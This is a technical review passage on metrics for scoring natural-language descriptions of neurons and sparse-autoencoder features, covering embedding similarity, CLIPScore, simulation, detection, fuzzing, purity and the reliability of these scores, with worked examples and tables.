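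Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosine similarity between BERT's vectors underestimates the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgments, even after controlling for words with several meanings. Descriptions of units often consist of common words such as "people" or "animals", so BERTScore may undervalue correct matches between them.

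Many encoders also place all texts in a narrow cone of directions, a property called anisotropy. Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out that unrelated texts then have a high cosine similarity, so the absolute value carries little information. They therefore trained their system to predict a vector closer to that of the right explanation than to those of other explanations.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check of whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given encoder. If reliability varies between encoders, the sensible response to Steck and colleagues is to check the encoder rather than abandon cosine similarity.

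### Errors that similarity scores can miss

**Antonyms and negation.** Encoders learn from context, and words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts, so they can have similar vectors. Suppose the candidate in the earlier example becomes "dog pictures outdoors", and the similarities of "outdoors" to the three reference words are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Precision and recall both become 0.87. The rescaled F1 rises from 0.29 to 0.56, although the longer description contradicts the reference.

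A negation may change only one token in many. For example, the reference might be "images of dogs playing in a park" and the candidate "images of dogs not playing in a park". If the seven shared words each have a hypothetical similarity of 0.95 and the best match for "not" has 0.6, F1 is 0.93, or 0.76 after rescaling with a baseline of 0.70. In practice, "not" also changes the vectors of the words around it, so the score may fall further.

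Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, and found it more robust than other metrics. The pairs mostly test word order rather than negation. An experimenter can test negation by scoring some references against their negations and against true paraphrases. If the two sets of scores overlap, the metric can't distinguish negations from paraphrases. An entailment classifier is better suited to detecting negation errors because it can label a pair as a contradiction.

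**Related concepts.** Oikarinen and Weng's results suggest that a wrong label can score well when it belongs to the same general area as the correct one. When CLIP-Dissect chose from the ImageNet class names, 95% of its labels were exactly right, which gives them a similarity of 1. The average over all labels was 0.99 with CLIP and 0.97 with mpnet, so the wrong labels must have averaged about 0.80 and 0.49. As measured by CLIP, the wrong class names were about as close to the correct ones as the average label from the 20,000-word vocabulary was.

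Judge models can make the same error if their instructions allow it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) told a judge to give "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" 4 out of 5 when the reference is "references to music". If a unit responds to all music and only a tenth of the music passages concern jazz, the jazz description misses 90% of the passages that activate the unit.

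**Shared style.** Explanations can also score well by imitating the typical form and content of the references. Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained a language model on explanations from the XPlainVerse dataset. Without guidance from their detector of AI-generated images, the model had a BERTScore of 65.3 on held-out XPlainVerse images, compared with 57.0 for a competing system, FakeVLM. On a different dataset, LOKI, the model scored 52.1 and FakeVLM scored 55.8. The model's lead on XPlainVerse therefore came at least partly from features specific to that dataset, which could include its writing style and the kinds of flaws it describes.

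Adding words to a candidate description never lowers BERTScore's recall if the other vectors stay the same, because each reference token gains another possible match. Precision instead favors short, safe descriptions, which have few words that could match badly. F1 limits both effects but does not remove them, so comparisons between methods should use descriptions of similar length.

Some evaluations count a description as correct if its similarity exceeds a fixed value. With CLIP, a cut-off of 0.75 would probably accept many of the wrong class names above, but with mpnet it would reject most of them. A cut-off of 0.5 on rescaled BERTScore would be more than one standard deviation above the average score between two people's captions of the same photograph. A cut-off needs to be set using pairs that people have labelled as equivalent or different, scored with the same encoder as the evaluation.

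Ranking can replace a cut-off. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) measures how often a generated caption is closer to its own image than to any other image in the test set. A researcher could likewise check whether a description is closer to its own reference than to those of other units. A generic description such as "various objects" would usually fail this test, even if its similarity to the correct reference were high. But the result depends on how similar the other references are, just as retrieval metrics depend on the pool of candidates.

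### References written by another explanation method

People can't write references for millions of sparse-autoencoder features, so researchers often use descriptions from another automatic method. High similarity then shows that the two methods agree, but both descriptions could be wrong. If 20% of the references are wrong, a perfectly accurate explainer would match only about 80% of them, while one that made the same mistakes as the other method could match them all.

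Li and colleagues' experiment shows the effect of imperfect references. They studied whether language models can learn to describe their own features. They trained several explainers on labels from Neuronpedia, a public website where a language model had written a label for each feature from text that activates it. They then tested the explainers on 1,550 new features of Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. GPT-4.1-mini judged how similar each description was to the Neuronpedia label, and a simulator measured how well the description predicted the feature's activations. Both scores are out of 100:

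| Source of the description | Similarity to the label | Prediction of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| SelfIE | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| The Neuronpedia label itself | 100 | 43.3 |

The Neuronpedia labels have perfect similarity by definition, but the trained model's descriptions predicted activations slightly better. Any difference from the labels would lower the model's similarity score, even where its description was an improvement.

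The two measures also rank the weaker methods differently. SelfIE inserts a feature's direction into an untrained copy of the model and asks the model to define it. Copying the label of the most similar training feature beats SelfIE by 18 points on similarity but does worse at predicting activations. The copied labels come from the same source as the references, so they probably share more of the references' wording and typical mistakes. The comparison is also less exact because SelfIE's scores are the best of five attempts.

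The activation scores also depend partly on Neuronpedia, because Li and colleagues trained the simulator on its labels. But the scores are based on how the simulator's predictions compare with recorded activations, so they can reveal errors that a comparison with the labels would miss.

Li and colleagues also examined 100 of the trained model's descriptions that had a similarity score of 0:

| Cause of the low score | Share |
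|---|---|
| The Neuronpedia label was ambiguous or wrong | 43.5% |
| The model's description was wrong | about 27% |
| The feature was too rarely active to describe easily | 18% |
| The judge missed a match | 11% |

One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia's label described technical terms about computing. The trained model correctly described comparisons and contrasts but received a score of 0.

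These percentages don't apply to all the labels, because Li and colleagues inspected only the lowest-scoring descriptions. They would have missed the opposite error, in which the model reproduces a wrong label and receives the maximum score. To estimate how common this error is, someone would need to check a sample of high-scoring descriptions against the features' activations.

### CLIPScore and visible content

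When the thing to explain is an image classifier's prediction, researchers can compare the explanation with the image and avoid written references. Hessel and colleagues introduced the standard metric for this kind of comparison in *CLIPScore* (2021). CLIP turns the image and the text into vectors v and c, and the score is:

CLIPScore = 2.5 · max(cos(c, v), 0)

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine similarity by 2.5 and sets negative values to 0, so a cosine of 0.30 gives 0.75. The factor only stretches the scale. The variant RefCLIPScore also uses human captions as references. It takes the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the candidate's similarity to the references, so values of 0.75 and 0.80 give 0.77.

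Hessel and colleagues designed the metric for image captions, where it agreed with human judgements better than earlier metrics that use references. It was weaker for news captions, which require knowledge that isn't in the picture, such as who the people shaking hands are and what they have just signed.

An explanation of a classifier's prediction also depends on how the classifier works, which the image doesn't show. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) argues that similarity to the image mainly rewards descriptions of visible content. In the paper's example, a classifier correctly identifies a brambling, a small finch, in a photograph with seeds on the ground. Two earlier methods based on CLIP similarity produced "feeding on ground" and "birdseed". Both phrases fit the photograph, but they fit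 many other birds too and don't explain why the classifier chose "brambling". The paper's method, which selects phrases by their influence on the classifier's output, produced "orange mottled plumage".

The objection follows from the formula, which contains the image and the text but not the classifier. One classifier might recognize bramblings by their plumage and another by birdseed, because its training photographs often showed the birds at feeders. The explanation "birdseed" would be faithful only for the second classifier, but its CLIPScore would be the same for both.

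A low score can still indicate that an explanation mentions something absent from the image. But a truthful explanation could score lower than a plain description of the scene if the classifier uses something that CLIP represents poorly, such as a faint texture.

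## Predicting a unit's activations from its description

An experimenter can also treat a description as a prediction and check it against the unit's recorded activations. For example, the description "pictures of dogs" implies that the unit will be active on images of dogs and inactive on everything else.

### An activation vector, a concept vector and a metric

Oikarinen and colleagues reduce 19 published evaluation methods to the same three parts:

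- The activation vector a lists the unit's activation on each input in the probing set.
- The concept vector c lists whether, or how strongly, the described concept is present in each input. People, a labelled dataset or a model can supply it.
- The metric turns the two vectors into one score.

Some metrics need yes-or-no values. The experimenter then counts the unit as active on a fixed share of the inputs, such as the 5% with the highest activations, and rounds the concept values to 0 or 1. Every input falls into one of four groups:

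| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit active | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Unit inactive | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The main metrics are:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN). This is the share of active inputs that show the concept.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). This is the share of inputs showing the concept that activate the unit.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
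- Intersection over union (IoU) = TP / (TP + FP + FN).
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).
- Pearson correlation = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²), where ā and c̄ are the means of the two vectors.
- Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) = Σ(Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) · Pᵢ. Here Rᵢ and Pᵢ are the recall and precision at each possible cut-off for the concept values, from the highest to the lowest.
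- Area under the ROC curve (AUC): the probability that a random active input has a higher concept value than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half.
- Mean activation difference (MAD): the unit's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it.

F1 equals 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), so these two metrics always rank descriptions in the same order.

The definitions of precision and recall here treat the description as the prediction and the unit as the truth. Other papers treat the unit as a detector for the concept, which swaps precision and recall. For example, some researchers show people a unit's top images and count how many fit the description. This measures recall as defined here, but Bolei Zhou and colleagues called it precision in a 2015 study of scene classifiers.

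The pet unit's activation vector is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, for the dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey and flamingo. The four candidate descriptions score as follows:

| Candidate | Concept vector | Recall | Precision | F1 | IoU | Correlation | AUPRC | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: domestic animals kept as companions | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: primates | 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.60 |
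| C: animals | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Undefined | 0.50 | 0.50 | Undefined |
| D: dogs | 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

F1 ranks the candidates A, D, C, B, whereas ROUGE-L ranked them B, D, C, A.

A has the same recall as C and the same precision as D, so neither metric is enough on its own. C's correlation is undefined because its concept vector is constant, which makes the denominator zero. If the probing set also had a picture of a chair, on which the unit is inactive, C's correlation would be 0.35. B's AUPRC of 0.50 is no better than that of C, which fits every image.

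Anyone can fill in the concept vector by hand for six images, but researchers need a procedure for thousands of texts or images. The most common procedures differ in who or what fills in the vector and on which inputs.

### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation, which became the usual way to score descriptions of units in language models. It has three steps:

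1. The experimenter selects text excerpts. In top-and-random sampling, some are the excerpts on which the unit is most active and the rest are random.
2. A simulator, a language model that has the description but not the activations, predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for every token.
3. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the recorded activations.

Suppose a text version of the pet unit has activations of 0, 8, 0, 0 and 6 on the words "My dog chased the cat". Given the description "dogs", the simulator might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.75 with the activations. Given "pets", it might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10, which raises the correlation to 0.98. The predictions don't have to match the activations in size, because rescaling them doesn't change the correlation.

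Top-and-random sampling saves money, because simulation is expensive and a few random excerpts would often contain no activation for a rarely active unit. It also changes the scores. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* notes that the scores of Bills and colleagues' descriptions are generally low, and lower still for neurons deeper in the network, but "more encouraging" with top-and-random sampling.

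Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. According to OpenAI's summary of the paper, more than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also warns that a high-scoring description states a correlation and could fail badly on texts unlike those in the sample.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced methods that take less compute and replace the predicted activations with yes-or-no judgements. They argue that this loses little for sparse-autoencoder features, which are exactly zero on almost all text. For such a feature, predicting whether a text activates it matters more than predicting how strongly.

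In detection, a language model receives the description and several passages, and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the language model decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

Paulo and colleagues scored each description on 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that don't. They took ten activating passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses 50 passages of each kind, each 32 tokens long. van der Ben and colleagues report each of the two scores as an AUC.

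EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, and detection reveals this because some activating passages contain "won't stop". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it would do well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token. Paulo and colleagues say that such descriptions, which capture the token but not its context, tend to score lower on detection.

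But detection can only penalize the broad description if the sample includes passages with "stop" in other contexts. If one passage in 1,000 is like this, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including any, so the broad description would usually get a perfect score. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the selection of non-activating examples needs more work.

At the study's prices, scoring 100,000 features with the language model Llama 70B cost about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing. Simulation cost $3,600 if the simulator predicted all tokens at once and $18,700 if it predicted them one by one. Another method, which cost about $50, uses the description as a search query and measures whether an encoder places it closer to passages that activate the feature than to other passages.

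To check the methods, people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted individual passages. The Spearman correlation between a method's scores and these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for the encoder method. The ratings seem to have been close to a measure of recall, since the best grade was for a description that accounts for the tokens' activation. Agreement with them is therefore weak evidence that a method can identify overly broad descriptions.

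Researchers usually write descriptions from only the top-activating examples. Sampling from the whole activation range also showed that these descriptions were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed many weakly activating ones.

### Purity

Puri and colleagues instead use the unit's activation to detect the described concept. A judge model rates passages of natural text as 0 (concept absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), and they discard those rated 1. Purity is the average precision from ranking the remaining passages by activation and counting those rated 2 as relevant. It is low if unrelated passages also activate the unit strongly.

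They also report responsiveness, which equals |2 · AUC − 1|, where AUC is the probability that a passage with the concept activates the unit more than a passage without it. The two measures can differ greatly when the concept is rare.

Suppose the text version of the pet unit is described as "dogs", and two passages about dogs have activations of 9 and 7, one about a cat has 8, and three about other topics have 0. Purity is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83 and responsiveness is 0.75. Adding 1,000 passages that aren't about dogs and don't activate the unit leaves purity at 0.83 but raises responsiveness to 0.999, because the cat passage is then only one of 1,004 passages that aren't about dogs.

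Purity is a poor test of concepts that appear in almost every image. On the original six images, "pictures of animals" has a purity of 1, because every image shows an animal and no order could put a wrong image near the top. Adding six images that show no animals and don't activate the unit would lower its purity to 0.75.

### Scoring on generated inputs

CoSy (Kopf et al., 2024) avoids labelling by testing the network on images generated from the description, like the last stage of Describe-and-Dissect. It compares the unit's activations on these images with its activations on a control set of ordinary images. The score is either the mean activation difference (MAD) between the two sets or the probability that a generated image activates the unit more than a control image does.

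Puri and colleagues' clarity score applies the same idea to text, with a language model writing passages that contain the concept.

Generated inputs are good at exposing descriptions that are too broad, but not ones that are too narrow. Suppose a unit activates only for pets, and 1% of the control images show pets. If the description is "pets" and the generator works well, every generated image activates the unit, and the probability is 0.99 + 0.01 / 2 = 0.995. If the description is "animals" and only 40% of the generated animals are pets, the probability falls to 0.70. The description "dogs" also scores 0.995, because every generated dog activates the unit and the generator draws no cats to show that the unit responds to them too.

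Oikarinen and colleagues explain this as a problem of missing labels. The method counts an image as showing the concept only if the generator made it for that purpose, but some control images may show the concept too. Missing labels barely change the usual metrics for generated inputs. This makes the metrics convenient, but it also means they can't detect a description that is too narrow. A remedy is to measure precision on generated inputs and recall on natural ones, then combine them into F1.

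### Tests with missing and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 metrics by damaging a correct concept vector and measuring whether the score fell. Their two tests imitate the two most common faults in a description:

- In the missing-labels test, they delete each positive label with a probability of one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
- In the extra-labels test, they add positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad.

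Each metric is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 more than 90% of the time in both tests, for real units and for idealized ones. The real units came from eight settings, including output and hidden units of image classifiers and output units of two GPT-2 models. The idealized units match their concept perfectly and are active on 0.01% to 49.9% of inputs.

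Five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. The table gives the share of real units whose score fell, averaged over the eight settings:

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
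| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |

The main cause of failure is that most concepts are rare. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 100,000 inputs. One description fits only 50 of those 100 inputs, and another fits all 100, plus 100 inputs on which the unit is inactive. A perfect description would score 1 on every metric.

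| Metric | Fits only half of the active inputs | Fits 100 extra inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| MAD | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Accuracy barely changes because it counts as correct the 99,800 or more inputs that neither activate the unit nor fit the description. AUC also barely changes because it compares active inputs with inactive ones, and the 100 false positives are only 0.1% of the inactive inputs. F1 and IoU leave out true negatives, so the errors are large relative to the 100 active inputs. If the unit were active on half of the inputs, both accuracy and AUC would fall noticeably in the extra-labels test.

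Taking equal numbers of active and inactive inputs doesn't fix this weakness of AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on their proportions. Random inactive inputs will still contain almost none of the false positives. The detection scores that van der Ben and colleagues compute as AUC have the same weakness if their inactive passages are random.

The averages don't show some weak results in individual settings. In the missing-labels test on a scene classifier's output units, F1 and IoU fell for only 57% of units, and AUPRC fell for 84%. Only correlation and cosine similarity exceeded 90% in all eight settings.

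Randomly deleted or added labels are artificial errors, so Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced concepts with their subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. With an image classifier, the conclusions about which metrics pass barely changed.

In their results, purity, which they call inverse AUPRC, did well on both tests with real units but failed the extra-labels test for the idealized unit that is active on 49.9% of inputs. Doubling a concept that common makes it cover almost every input, as "animals" does in the six-image set. Purity is therefore a reasonable choice for sparse-autoencoder features, which are rarely active.

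If one metric fails only the missing-labels test and another fails only the extra-labels test, their harmonic mean usually passes both. F1 combines precision and recall in this way.

### Units with known concepts

The label tests only check that a score moves in the right direction, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each metric scores correct descriptions higher than wrong ones. They used units whose concept is known, mostly output units, and scored every pair of unit and candidate description. They then ranked all the pairs by score and computed the AUPRC of this ranking, which is 1 if every correct pair comes before every wrong one and near 0 for random scores.

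Averaged over ten set-ups, correlation did best with 0.88. Recall reached 0.67, and correlation with top-and-random sampling reached 0.66. The two right-hand columns show results for one ImageNet classifier, first with its 1,000 class names as candidates and then with units and names for 400 broader categories added:

| Metric | Ten set-ups | Class names only | Broader categories added |
|---|---|---|---|
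| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| MAD | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

All of these metrics look perfect when the candidate descriptions are only class names. No class contains another, so no candidate is merely too broad or too narrow. Recall is almost useless once the candidates for a terrier unit include "dog" or "animal". An experimenter who validates a metric only on unrelated candidates could therefore choose a very poor one.

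Metrics that use the full range of activations did somewhat better on average than those that divide activations into active and inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that dividing them discards information and that no single cut-off suits every unit. This ranking may not hold for hidden units, but the label tests apply to them too, because failures on those tests result from the metrics' formulas.

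### How high simulation scores coexisted with low F1

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, had already found a serious problem with top-and-random sampling in practice. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. These descriptions were among the best 0.6% in Bills and colleagues' collection.

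Huang and colleagues tested each description in two directions:

- For precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. They then measured how often these words activated the neuron.
- For recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 decided whether each word fits the description.

In a manual check, more than 95% of the test sentences were valid, and the faulty and ambiguous ones were removed. The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0, so the descriptions did contain information about their neurons. But about a third of the words that should have activated a neuron did not, and half of the words that activated it did not fit its description. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active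 on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The simulation scores used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give an example of a bad description that can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the description predicts their activations correctly. The error appears only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If 0.1% of excerpts contain "2001", the probability of this is 1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the simulator can score perfectly with a description whose precision is 0.5. Huang and colleagues' test would detect the error because about half of its sentences would contain "2001".

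Low recall has a different cause. The top excerpts show what activates a neuron most strongly, and five random excerpts are unlikely to include many of its weaker activations. Huang and colleagues also set a strict standard by counting any activation above zero as active. A description of what activates a neuron strongly could be useful even if it doesn't cover every weak activation. Their precision measure also gives each listed word equal weight, although some words are much more common than others. These choices affect the exact numbers, but the gap between a simulation score of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.56 is still large enough to matter. Huang and colleagues also tested the neurons by intervention, and the results were even worse.

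Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1. All 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely. The result shows that simulation scores can't identify the best descriptions among the highest-scoring ones, but they may still be useful over their full range.

Puri and colleagues found something similar in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used descriptions from a system trained for high simulation scores, and many of those with high scores had low purity. When they kept only the 10% with the highest simulation scores, clarity and responsiveness barely improved and purity got worse. Because the system was trained to maximize one score, it probably didn't learn to avoid errors that the score doesn't measure.

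Top-and-random samples remain usable if the experimenter corrects for the sampling. In Oikarinen and colleagues' version, 25 of the 50 inputs come from the top 0.2% of activations. If there are 100,000 inputs, each of these represents 8 inputs, while each of the other 25 represents about 4,000. Weighting each input by the number it represents removes the bias on average, but scores from such small samples are still unstable. If false positives make up 0.1% of all inputs, 25 random inputs will miss them about 97.5% of the time, and a single one in the sample would count as about 4,000 inputs.

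### Errors in the concept vector

Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing their tests is necessary for a good metric but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passed both tests, but it depends on a unit's average activation. When they added 1 to every activation of a set of units with known concepts, cosine similarity's result in the ranking test fell below 0.05, while all the other metrics stayed the same. The next layer of a network can cancel such a constant, so the constant is irrelevant to the unit's function. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the averages first.

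Even the best metric depends on a correct concept vector. In the ImageNet test with broader categories, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the true labels with predictions from SigLIP, a model that matches images with texts. Correlation's score fell from 0.94 to 0.70 and AUPRC's from 0.88 to 0.75, so the source of the labels also affected which metric did best.

Labelling errors are most harmful for rare concepts. Suppose a concept is present in 10 of 10,000 inputs, and the unit is active on exactly those 10. A labeller finds all 10 but also wrongly marks 1% of the other inputs, which is about 100. The perfect description has a precision of 10/110 = 0.09 and an F1 of 0.17, although its AUC is still 0.995. Precision and F1 can detect a slightly broad description, but they are also sharply lowered by a small rate of labelling errors, so a low F1 may mean that the labels are bad rather than the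 description.

Judge models make enough errors to matter here. Puri and colleagues compared several models' ratings of whether a text passage shows a concept against those of GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model whose own ratings can also be wrong. GPT-4o mini agreed with it on 93% of about 243,000 passages without the concept and 79% of about 20,000 that clearly showed it. It disagreed on about 16,000 of the passages without the concept, nearly as many as clearly showed it. Some of these disagreements do no harm, because Puri and colleagues discard passages that a judge rates as partly showing the concept. The smallest model they tested, Llama 3.2 1B, agreed on only 64% of the passages without the concept and 21% of those that clearly showed it.

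Human labels are slow and expensive to collect for every metric except recall, which only requires raters to look at inputs that activate the unit. The other metrics also need labels for inactive inputs, most of which don't show the concept. This helps explain why so many crowdsourced studies used only the images that activate a unit most strongly.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) presents a crowdsourced study that covers the rest of the activation range. Two raters labelled each of 90 inputs per neuron, for 200 neurons and five description methods. Labelling all 1,000 neuron-description pairs cost $720. Correlations were lower with the raters' labels than with SigLIP's, perhaps because the raters made errors, but the methods ranked in the same order.

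A later version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), uses three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, at about $2.20 for each combination. Even with 540 ratings, the expected error in the correlation is around 20% to 25%, depending on how the experimenter combines the raters' answers. That is accurate enough to compare methods over many neurons, but not to tell whether one neuron's description is slightly better than another.

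## How stable activation-prediction scores are

Scoring the same feature twice on different random samples of passages may give two different results. If the gap is large, a difference between two papers' scores may come from their sampling rather than their autoencoders. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how large these gaps are, but did not study whether the scores capture interpretability.

### What the experiments varied

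They used sparse autoencoders trained on two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. They scored descriptions by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, and changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

| Part changed | Versions |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile (the autoencoders' training text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
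| Draw | Five random sets of ten passages, each from the 100 that activate the feature most |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini |
| Paraphrase | The original description and three rewordings |
| Architecture | Three kinds of sparse autoencoder |

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. Changing the corpus or the draw changed both the passages and the description. In the other two pipeline experiments, both explainers received the same passages, and the scorer tested all the rewordings on the same passages.

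### The intraclass correlation coefficient

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

It is 1 if every feature gets the same score each time. van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values from 0.75 good. To estimate it from k scores per feature, let B be k times the variance of the features' mean scores, and W the average variance of the scores within a feature. The simplest version, which they used for draws, is:

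ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) · W)

Suppose three features have these scores in two draws:

| Feature | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The means have a variance of 0.04, so B is 0.08. The variances within the features are 0.02, 0 and 0.02, so W is 0.013. The ICC is (0.08 − 0.013) / (0.08 + 0.013) = 0.71.

If the means had been 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, with the same W, the ICC would be −0.45. The measurements would be no noisier, but the features would be too similar to distinguish. In medicine, too, choosing participants with larger age differences can raise the coefficient, as *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* points out. The true ICC can't be negative, so a negative result is just a poor estimate, as Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass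 correlation*.

### Scores under new passages and new wording

Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B:

| Part changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
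| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Every coefficient is poor with new passages, but with the same passages the coefficients are good or nearly good for detection, and good for simulation under paraphrase. The choice of passages therefore seems to matter more than the wording of the description.

A low value for a new corpus may reflect a real difference in what a feature responds to, rather than an error. For example, one Pythia feature had a simulation score of 0.81 on the Pile, with a description about products and services, and 0.44 on Wikipedia, with a description about disclosures and directives. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this explanation, but note that the ICC was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. The explanation also can't account for differences between random draws from one corpus.

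Small samples can probably make activation-prediction scores unstable. Detection used ten active and ten inactive passages per feature, so one changed verdict moves the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation between features in the draw experiment. Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages, so one changed verdict moves their score by only 0.005. Simulation may have had the same problem as detection. The paper describes it as a prediction for every token, but the printed prompt specifies one number per text, and a correlation over a few texts is very noisy.

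Van der Ben and colleagues' case against fuzzing is also weaker than it looks. They conclude that fuzzing responds to surface wording and shouldn't be used alone, but its average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, where 0.5 is chance. A test that barely beats chance can't separate good descriptions from bad ones, whatever their wording. Some estimates are also very uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for fuzzing with a new explainer on Pythia runs from −0.13 to 0.65.

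### Whole draws that score high or low

The mean simulation score changed greatly from draw to draw:

| Model | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

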